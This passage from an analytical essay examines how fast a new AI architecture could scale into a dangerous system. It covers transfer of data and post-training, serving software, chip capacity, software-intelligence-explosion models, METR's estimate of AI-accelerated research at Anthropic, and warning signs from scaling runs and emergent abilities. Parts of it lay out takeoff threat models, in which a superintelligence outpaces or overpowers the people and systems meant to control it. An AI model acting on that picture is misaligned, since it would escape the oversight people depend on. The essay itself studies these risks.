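Existing text and code carry over best to a new architecture. Trained on the same kind of data as Olmo 3, Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score and 35% fewer to reach the same error in predicting web text. Reinforcement learning environments, which combine tasks with programs that check the answers, should also work for any system that can write text or issue commands. Reusing this material would be valuable because companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts, though it would matter less for Byrnes's brain-like learner.

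Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, transferred less well to the hybrid. The Olmo team gave the hybrid nearly the same post-training as the transformer. The finished hybrid was 4.5 points ahead on MMLU but solved only 10% of the problems from a 2024 high school mathematics contest, compared with 24% for the transformer. After an earlier stage, in which both models wrote out long reasoning, the scores had been much closer, at 66% for the hybrid and 70% for the transformer.

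Many of the training examples are answers written by stronger models. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who led this work, gave his best guess that the hybrid is different enough to need examples from different models. The scores also depended on details of the software that generated the answers being scored, so the architecture may not be responsible for the whole gap.

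### Serving software

In March 2026, Lambert called open-source software support for new architectures "horrific" and expected support for this type of hybrid to need another three to six months of work. The settings that kept the hybrid numerically stable also made it so slow that reinforcement learning took more GPU time than for the transformer. Fixes came quickly, and in April the team projected that a full course of reinforcement learning with 32,000-token answers would take 59,000 GPU-hours for the hybrid, even with the slow settings, and 74,000 for the transformer.

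Commercial serving has taken longer to adapt. One difficulty is reusing stored results when a user continues a conversation. Under full attention, the results for the first thousand tokens remain valid whatever follows them. A recurrent layer keeps overwriting its summary of the earlier tokens, so the software has to save copies at chosen points and can resume only from those. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes a storage system rebuilt to handle both kinds of layer together.

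Mamba appeared in December 2023, but vLLM, a widely used serving program, treated hybrids as experimental until about November 2025, according to PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025). In April 2026, vLLM added support for running hybrids with some machines processing the prompt and others generating the answer, another standard technique (vLLM, 2026). LMCache, which stores and reuses results, now supports several recent hybrids, including Kimi K3, according to its guide *Hybrid Attention Models*. Developers can also choose a design that avoids the problem. MiniMax's M3 uses sparse attention that keeps stored results in their ordinary form, and VentureBeat reported that this would remove the rounding and reuse problems the company had faced.

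A lab with a thousandfold gain would have far more reason to hurry than the volunteers and companies behind these programs did. It could also use a slow, expensive version internally while its engineers worked on a commercial one. Weak serving software would therefore delay releasing products and running many copies much more than it would delay training a dangerous system.

### Skilled people

*Olmo Hybrid* has twenty-two authors, though the project changed only one kind of layer in a fairly small model. A few of them did much of the engineering. Tyler Romero ran the three stages of training before post-training, made training faster, wrote code to split long texts across chips and helped correct the serving software. People with these skills could work on most architectures, and the largest labs employ many more such people than the Allen Institute does.

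A new learning rule would also require people who understood it, and at first only its inventors might. Rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, but they already knew how to train transformers. Researchers could take longer to learn a method that had little in common with their previous work.

### What existing models could supply

People who expect a jump can answer that today's language models would provide much of what a new architecture lacks, because they can write kernels, produce training text and grade answers. The Olmo team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write some of the reasoning examples for its hybrid model. Lambert's explanation of the mixed results suggests that such training data may need to be adjusted for each new model, but adjusting existing data should be faster than creating it from scratch.

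A lab could also convert a trained transformer, as Amazon does with priming. Conversion is easiest when the new layer takes the same inputs as the old one. Attention and Gated DeltaNet both describe each token with three lists of numbers, so engineers can copy the parameters that produce those lists and train the new layer to imitate the old one. If conversion still took less than 1% of the original compute for a model trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a million H100s could finish it in about a day and a half. The converted model would start with roughly the old model's abilities, so a jump in ability would require further training.

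Byrnes's scenario avoids most of these costs because its training runs are cheap and use hardly any text. His example run takes 58 days on ten H100s and costs about $42,000. If the first program were 20 times too slow, finishing in the same time would take 200 H100s and cost about $840,000. If the program also needed 32-bit arithmetic, the run might take 3,000 H100s and cost $13 million, which a large lab could afford but most small groups could not.

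If a new method needed a frontier-scale training run, the lab would have to do much of the engineering to make the program efficient before starting the run. With a program 20 times too slow, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP on a million H100s would take about eight years instead of five months.

### How much of the fleet a lab could redirect

Five leading developers controlled less than half of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Cloud companies rent out many of the others, often under multi-year contracts. A lab could offer more money for capacity as it became available, but it would struggle to take over a large data center within weeks if another company was using it.

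A lab can switch its own chips between tasks much faster. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that it moved machines from serving to research and training at night, when fewer people used its models. Over one day, it used 278 eight-GPU machines for serving at the peak and 227 on average, so on average about 18% of its peak serving capacity was free for other work. A lab would have to turn customers away to free much more than that. It might do so for a few weeks if it were confident of a huge gain, but a small test of an unfamiliar architecture would be a weak reason to give up income from customers.

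Suppose a lab has 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and uses half of them to serve customers. Suppose also that half of the rest are at one site, with connections fast enough for a single training run. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take those 500,000 chips about a month, and a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take more than nine months.

Chips that a company bought for serving may not help with a large training run. Nvidia's L40S, for example, lacks the direct high-speed links that these runs rely on. But serving chips could help with reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is nearly the same work as serving. Generating attempts was the bottleneck in the Olmo team's plans. A system that learned from its own actions could use serving chips in the same way, if separate copies could pool what they learned.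 The company could also use these chips to run many copies of the finished system.

Conversion could free some of these chips before the new training run started. If a converted model served customers twice as fast, the lab in this example would need only half of its serving chips. That would free another 500,000 H100-equivalents, unless faster or cheaper service led customers to use it more.

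## Could AI systems doing the research remove the delay?

The length of most past delays depended on how fast human researchers worked. AI systems that proposed designs, wrote the code and ran the tests around the clock might have found the transformer or a working diffusion model years earlier. They could not have shortened the wait for the graphics cards that AlexNet ran on or the protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from.

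Some people at leading labs expect AI systems that can do this research soon. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an AI could also look for a replacement for the transformer and do much of the engineering to scale it up.

### The software intelligence explosion

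Eth and Davidson (2025) examined what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. Their report, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, was written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. By "software" they mean everything except the chips, including architectures, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who then improve the software again. A *software intelligence explosion* occurs if this loop makes progress faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

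Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the AIs' research capacity grows faster than the work required. Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The first doubling takes two months, and the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

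Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes q times as long as the one before:

q = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. A thousandfold gain in efficiency is about ten doublings. The table assumes that r stays constant and that the first doubling takes one month, a figure Eth and Davidson chose for illustration.

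| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

At the usual rate of threefold a year, the same gain takes 6.3 years. If r is 0.5, automated research would be much slower, because today's pace depends on growing numbers of chips and researchers, while the number of chips stays fixed in the model.

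The best data on r come from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared efficiency gains with the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures exclude fine-tuning and entirely new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. They gave a 30% to 60% chance of an explosion if hardware stayed constant and nobody deliberately slowed the process.

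That range for r includes both the slowest row of the table and some of the fastest, so the data do not settle the question. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* also predicts vast improvement within months to years from software alone, but since December 2025 it has carried a warning that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

Training time is a separate limit, because each new generation of AI may have to finish training before it can help. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine tenths as long, any number would fit into 20 months. Developers would have to use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the runs, which would leave less for improving the models.

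Forethought later modelled the size of such an explosion, assuming that the compute for experiments stayed constant. Davidson concluded that it would probably compress more than three years of AI progress, but probably not more than ten, into less than one year. A thousandfold gain from a new architecture would equal roughly three years of progress. Ordinary improvements could therefore add up to a jump of that size without any single major discovery.

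### Experiments need chips

Automated researchers can think of more experiments, but the supply of chips limits how many they can run. A million H100s at 40% utilization perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for about 3,500 tests of 10^22 FLOP each. If a million AI researchers each wanted one such test, they would wait up to nine and a half months. If each test took 10^24 FLOP, the cluster could finish only about 35 a day.

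Economists would ask whether compute and research labor are substitutes or complements. A standard formula for the pace of research is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labor and C is compute for experiments, both measured relative to their present levels. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the two are substitutes, and more labor can always speed up research. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how fast research can go. At ρ = −0.5, with compute fixed, even unlimited labor could make research only four times as fast.

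*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted formulas of this kind to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute and labor came out as strong substitutes in the basic version, but as strong complements in a version that assumed useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The ceiling therefore depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the largest models grow.

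Josephson thinks small experiments often fail to show what will work at large scale. He estimates that perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains came from advances whose value appears only then, so the speed of a takeoff depends on how easily AI systems can find more of them. Eth and Davidson reply that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. Plentiful AI labor could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from each result. Every efficiency gain also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment.

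They concede that one effect would not show up in their historical data. As the number of chips grew, researchers kept reaching new scales, where easy improvements were available. With hardware fixed, those improvements would run out. Epoch AI considers the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the bottleneck.

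For a new architecture, the compute bottleneck would matter more after the discovery than before it. The first transformer far outperformed older systems after a training run so small that a million H100s could do the arithmetic for ten million such runs in a day. Finding a design that good depends far more on ideas than on chips. Confirming that it trains well at full scale takes large runs, which would occupy the cluster for just as long even if AI systems planned them.

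### Architectures and speedups found by AI

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made one of the matrix multiplication kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google used the kernel on its own leading models, so the gain held at large scale. But AlphaEvolve did not change the architecture, and at a threefold improvement each year, 1% is about three days of progress.

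ASI-ARCH, which a group of mostly Shanghai-based researchers released two months later, did search for architectures. Its AI agents proposed new forms of linear attention, wrote the code, trained the models and studied the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, the group counted 106 designs that beat the earlier designs it used for comparison. The agents tested their ideas in models of about 20 million parameters, and the group checked the most promising designs at 340 million.

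Those checks only partly guard against luck. If none of the 1,773 designs had been any better, a test at the usual 5% threshold would still have passed about 89 of them. The group also did not train any of the winners at billions of parameters. At that scale, most of the human-designed modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested brought no gain. ASI-ARCH showed that AI can run the whole cycle of architecture research unaided, but the designs it found were variations on a known one, with small gains.

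AI systems have improved quickly at speeding up small training runs. In mid-2025, researchers at Meta asked AI agents to reproduce known improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, and the agents struggled even with detailed hints. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving a 12-layer version of nanochat, which he wrote. The agent found about 20 changes that helped, and they also worked in a 24-layer version. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. However, the 24-layer model is still tiny by current standards.

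Anthropic tests its models on a fixed task, speeding up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to a summary by the AI wiki jc-aiwiki. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code is slow, so it leaves far more room for improvement than the tuned programs that labs use for their largest runs. The test also measures how much faster a given training method can run, whereas a better architecture would have to reduce the computation itself.

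### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence from inside a leading lab comes from Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark (2026) reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments. It could also work out how to solve a vague engineering problem, though people still supplied the goal. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

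In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic reported that the speedup was mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. The model's overall ability score was the highest yet but in line with the long-run trend. In a public report in August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the research was going more than twice as fast.

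METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about models, compute and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

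The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration within a year.

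Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But METR took no payment from Anthropic and had criticized the company before. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report gave little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

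If the estimate is roughly right, eight times as much code has come with only twice as much progress. Inflated line counts explain part of the difference. The rest would be expected if judgment or compute for experiments now limits progress more than programming does.

A factor of two is also far from the loop that Eth and Davidson describe, in which AI does all the research. If AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8, and efficiency gains speed up equally, a thousandfold efficiency gain would take 3.5 years instead of 6.3. This speedup would already help a lab that has a new architecture, especially since it is largest in engineering, which makes up much of the work after a discovery. It would help less with finding the architecture.

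Outside groups may benefit less than the labs from AI systems that do research. In June, Anthropic began limiting how much Claude helps with work on frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or software for large clusters, because recent models could accelerate their own development. But a small group testing a brain-like algorithm on ten chips would need little of that help.

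### A shorter delay in a changed world

AI systems doing the research could shorten the delay between a discovery and a frontier-scale training run from years to months. These systems would already have to be very capable, and companies would probably be using them for a lot of other work. The more they shorten the delay, the more capable they must be before the new architecture arrives.

The new system would then be less likely to surprise anyone. Existing AI could already have found and fixed many of the vulnerabilities in the world's computers, and developers could use it to study the new system. The jump would also be smaller than one from today's models, because existing AI would be more capable by then. But income from strong language models would pay for more chips that the new system could also run on, so the hardware overhang might be larger.

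Byrnes thinks neither consequence matters much. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he groups language models with search engines as aids to human researchers. He also thinks that once the new paradigm looked impressive, so little work would remain that automating it would hardly change the takeoff.

Language models are no longer comparable to a search engine, because they run experiments as well as skilled people do and account for most of a doubling in a leading lab's progress. Byrnes can still point out that they speed up research judgment the least, and finding a new paradigm requires that judgment. His claim about the remaining work does not depend on language models. But if Greenblatt is right that the first version will be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, years of improvement would remain, and automated research would matter a great deal.

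Byrnes also doubts that the world will have changed enough to help. He expects language models to be better, cheaper and much more widespread, and people to take them for granted as they do cell phones. He rejects Christiano's prediction that the economy will double within a four-year period before superintelligence arrives.

Byrnes argues that even if he is wrong about that, and AI of roughly ordinary human ability works all over the world for five years, it would not use up the "free energy", the opportunities a more capable system could exploit. A superintelligence may still find a great deal to exploit where mediocre AIs can find nothing more, and it could outbid or overpower all of them. He thinks the same would hold if the transition took three or five steps, because at least one step would be large enough for the newest system to crush everything that came before it.

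He also does not expect AI to help much in making the new system safe. He thinks language models will not become good enough to work as independent researchers. The new kind of AI would be good enough, but by then it would be much easier to turn it into superintelligence than to work out how to control it.

The argument about steps is strong only if the total jump is enormous. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, divided into five equal steps, is about fourfold per step. Effective compute has recently grown fifteenfold a year, so a fourfold gain is about six months of normal progress, and six-month leads have not let one AI company crush the others. Byrnes has a much larger jump in mind, from AI of ordinary human ability to a million very fast copies of a scaled-up von Neumann. Nobody knows how many fourfold steps that would take, or whether defenders using the previous generation of AI could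 keep up at each one.

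## What warning signs would come first

The people developing a new architecture would know far more about it than anyone else because they would see the result of every training run. Outsiders might see an early paper and then nothing until a product came out, which would make it hard for defenders to prepare.

### The ladder of runs

Labs usually scale up a new method through a series of training runs, each perhaps ten times as large as the one before. After each run, they fit a curve to the models' errors so far and use it to predict the next model's error. If that model does worse than predicted, they look for the cause before spending more.

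Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer described on the Dwarkesh Podcast how researchers test changes to a model. They run small experiments that take an hour or two, scale up the promising changes one at a time, then combine those that still work. Shazeer said the combinations fail about half the time. Faults are hard to find because a network with a bug in its code often still trains, only slightly worse.

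Labs sometimes skip intermediate-sized training runs when they know the architecture well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained small models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and then went straight to 3.8 × 10^25, which is 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. Meta used the small runs to estimate that the best size for the final model was 402 billion parameters, and it chose 405 billion. At the speed Meta reported for its 16,384 H100s, the final run would have taken 67 days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

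Smaller companies may skip tests at intermediate model sizes because they lack the chips to run them. Latent Space quotes Yi Tay, a co-founder of the startup Reka, as saying that systematic scaling means picking the best candidates at each of several sizes, for example 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters. Reka was short of chips until December 2023 and had to rely on many "Yolo runs", his term for training runs made without such tests. It released its largest model in April 2024.

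Meta, OpenAI and Reka were all training transformers, and extrapolating far from measured results would be riskier with a new architecture. The usual formula for error has three unknowns (the error floor, the height of the curve and the scaling exponent), so it would take a fourth run to test the curve, which can pass exactly through three results and still be wrong.

### Five months or almost three years

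The two timelines below start from a promising result at 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which takes ten H100s about two weeks. Both end with a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the estimated size of the largest runs of late 2026. Both timelines assume that the lab can use up to a million H100s at 40% utilization.

| Assumption | Fast timeline | Slow timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Runs between the first result and the final run | 2, each 100 times larger than the last | 5, each 10 times larger than the last |
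| Length of each attempt | 1.4 days | 14.5 days |
| Failed attempts at each size | None | 2 |
| Redesign after each failure | None needed | 60 days |
| Analysis after each success | 5 days | 5 days |
| Final run | 145 days | 145 days |
| Total | 158 days | 988 days |

The slow total is 5 × (3 × 14.5 + 2 × 60 + 5) + 145 days, or about 2.7 years. The number of failures and the time for redesign are guesses. Shazeer said that half of combined changes fail. At that rate, there would be one failure per success on average, and the total would fall to about 20 months.

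Failures add the most time to the slow timeline, which would take eight months without them. It would take 15 months if each redesign took a week instead of 60 days, as it might if AI systems did the research. With only two intermediate sizes, it would take 16 months. With ten times as many chips for the first four sizes, it would still take 27 months.

In the fast timeline, the final run takes 145 of the 158 days, so the total depends mostly on the size of that run and the number of available chips. With half a million H100s, the total would be about ten months. If a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP were enough to produce a dangerous system, the total would be less than a month.

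The slow timeline is not especially pessimistic, since it allows about five and a half months for each tenfold increase in compute, and the transformer took nine months on average. The fast timeline requires everything to work on the first attempt, which seems unlikely for a design with no established scaling recipe.

If Byrnes is right about training compute, neither timeline gives much warning, because the developers would have to notice the danger during the small experiments before the first result.

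### Whether a smooth curve warns of new abilities

A forecast of a model's error in predicting text does not directly show what the model will be able to do. In 2022, this gap led to a debate about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero at three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

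GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training goal might have caused the failure. The design was not the obstacle, because Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed the test after training with about eight times as much compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability p and must get all L digits right to earn any credit. Its chance of success is about p^L, so with five digits, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer's team counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. With larger test sets, they also found that small models were already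 doing better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities previously listed for one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

This explains the addition results well, but it is only partly reassuring because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack needs 20 correct steps in a row, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, and one that reaches 99% succeeds in 82%. A developer who measured the separate steps would see this jump coming, but might be surprised by it if they recorded only completed attacks.

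Some jumps also remain when researchers give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the right answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on a Chinese equivalent. This probability began to rise only after the error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. If researchers knew that level, they could use a smooth error curve to predict roughly when the ability would appear. But the level could differ for a new architecture, because models with nearly the same error can have very different abilities, as in a recent example cited in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

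Chance can also contribute to a sudden jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, changing only the random starting point between models of the same size. At many sizes, some models could handle longer numbers than they had seen in training, while the rest mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a single series of runs across sizes could show a sudden jump. Most of these experiments used very small networks, so the effect may be weaker in large ones.

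If 20% of training runs at a given size acquired a dangerous skill, a lab that did one run would miss it 80% of the time. Ten runs would reduce that to 11%. A lab can afford ten runs at the smaller sizes but probably not near the largest, where the warning would be most relevant.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness within training. The study covered ten versions of each of five small language models, which ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated pattern, all versions of the two largest models succeeded, but some versions of the smaller ones never did. The skill appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to, and this happened at different points in training for different versions. Copying those attention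 patterns into a copy of the model from slightly earlier in training was enough to make it show the skill.

On one artificial task, a network without ordinary attention learned the necessary pattern about ten times as well as a transformer. This is a small result, but it suggests developers could not rely on their experience with transformers to predict when a new architecture would acquire a skill.

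### Forecasting skills from smaller models

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but they left out the 15 hardest problems. On another test, smaller models had done worse as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

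Later studies differ on how often this works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Changing the test format or the text used to measure error sometimes altered the trend completely.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting scores directly from training compute. Across 12 tests, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by about two percentage points on average. But they fitted the curves only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, so the method can show how fast a visible skill will improve but cannot warn of a skill that has not appeared yet.

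*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can detect progress earlier by measuring how well a model predicts each successive token of an expert's written solution to a problem. A model that cannot solve the problem may still predict many of the right steps. Rankings of 18 models based on a combination of several such measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with their actual results on difficult tests, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on ordinary prediction error. During training, the method forecast scores across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of earlier methods.

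An 18-fold range covers more than one rung of a typical ladder, so a lab could use the method before its final run. Patel and colleagues note that most older methods need either models at several sizes or scores well above chance, and a new architecture may have neither. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trained a network to forecast scores from the past results of public models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard formula, and it also worked on architectures that were not in its training data.

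These methods are useful for new language models, even unusual ones. They would be much less useful for Byrnes's brain-like learner, which might not assign probabilities to words and would have no earlier public models to learn from.

### Systems that go on learning after their tests

An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed after release, so tests done beforehand still apply to the model people use, although better tools or instructions may bring out more of its abilities. A system that kept learning would gradually come to differ from the version its developers tested. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes warns that such an AI might not understand something during a test but work it out later.

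If the system learned a hundred times as fast as a person, the minimum Byrnes assumes for training, it would gain more than a year of experience every four days, so annual or even monthly tests would be almost useless. Developers could instead repeat the tests after a fixed amount of learning, or turn learning off in the copies they release. Turning it off would make the earlier tests valid again, but it would also remove the main reason to buy a system like the one Core Automation wants to build.

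Testing how quickly a copy of the model can learn an unfamiliar skill would be more informative than testing what it already knows. For dangerous skills, however, this would mean teaching the copy what the developers want to prevent, so they would need secure containment first.

### What developers and outsiders would see

The GPT-4 report shows how much outsiders can miss before a model is released. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The public then learned that it scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, training compute or detailed architecture. Outsiders saw a single large jump where the developers had seen a series of runs and forecasts.

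Outsiders can learn more from public models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of training compute. On four of six tests, this ceiling stayed nearly constant from one period to the next, but in mathematics it kept rising. A much better architecture would show up as a group of models well above the old ceiling. For example, the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems, so a model that reached that score with 10^21 FLOP would deserve immediate attention.

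High scores from a small model would not prove that its architecture was responsible, because better training data or training on a larger model's answers can also raise scores. Detecting this sign also requires developers to release their models and disclose how much compute they used, and a lab that thought it had a thousandfold advantage would have good reason to do neither.

A large training run would be hard to hide completely because it needs a large data center. But from outside, a data center training a new architecture would look much like one training a transformer.

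### What people knew before o1

Reasoning models are a real example of how much warning people get. OpenAI's staff knew from early 2019 that the company planned to combine a large language model with reinforcement learning. The researchers on the project could see progress long before the o1 preview in September 2024.

Outsiders knew some of the ingredients. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as an emergent ability. On math problems, it beat direct answers only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. The same year, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that trained a model on whichever of its own explanations led to correct answers.

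More specific hints came in November 2023, when Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough, although it was solving only grade-school mathematics. In July 2024, Reuters described a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. Attentive outsiders therefore had about ten months' notice that OpenAI was working on something important. But they had no scaling curve and few results, so they could not tell how large the improvement would be or when it would come.

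Small experiments would not have helped much. In models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, writing out the steps seemed to be one of many tricks with little or no benefit, so a researcher who tested it only on small models could reasonably have dropped it. People would be most likely to overlook this kind of early sign in a new architecture too.

The release of o1 was a warning, because labs took most of another year to scale up its method, and anyone could try the early models in the meantime.

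### A stage that looks irrelevant

Byrnes expects less public warning from a new paradigm. He thinks it will seem obscure and be good only for toy demonstrations and niche uses until at most two years before superintelligence. He also thinks progress toward AGI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code, so people could read the decisive paper without recognizing it among thousands of others.

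Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is looking for a more powerful paradigm presents the work as a way to make AI safer, for example by making it more controllable or robust. He thinks most of them are sincere. Governments and campaigners who worry about language models could therefore end up supporting the research he considers most dangerous. He wants safety researchers to prepare tests and containment while the new paradigm still seems unimportant.

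Recognizing the right paper would create another problem. If the method became widely known, many groups could use it and takeoff would be even faster. If its developers kept it secret, outsiders could not assess the risks or do much of the safety research. Byrnes sees no good way to get both public scrutiny and a slow takeoff.

The usual reply is that somebody would sell a useful weak version first. The o1 preview fits this, and investors are already funding alternatives to the transformer whose published results are modest. Byrnes himself allows that an early version of the new paradigm might make money in robotics. This concedes more than he seems to think, because existing robots learn new jobs far more slowly than people do, and a commercial robot that learned one within hours would be strong public evidence of a new kind of learner.

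How much warning time outsiders would get from such a product depends on how fast its successors were improving, which only the developers would know. The developers could share this by publishing forecasts before each large training run. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.
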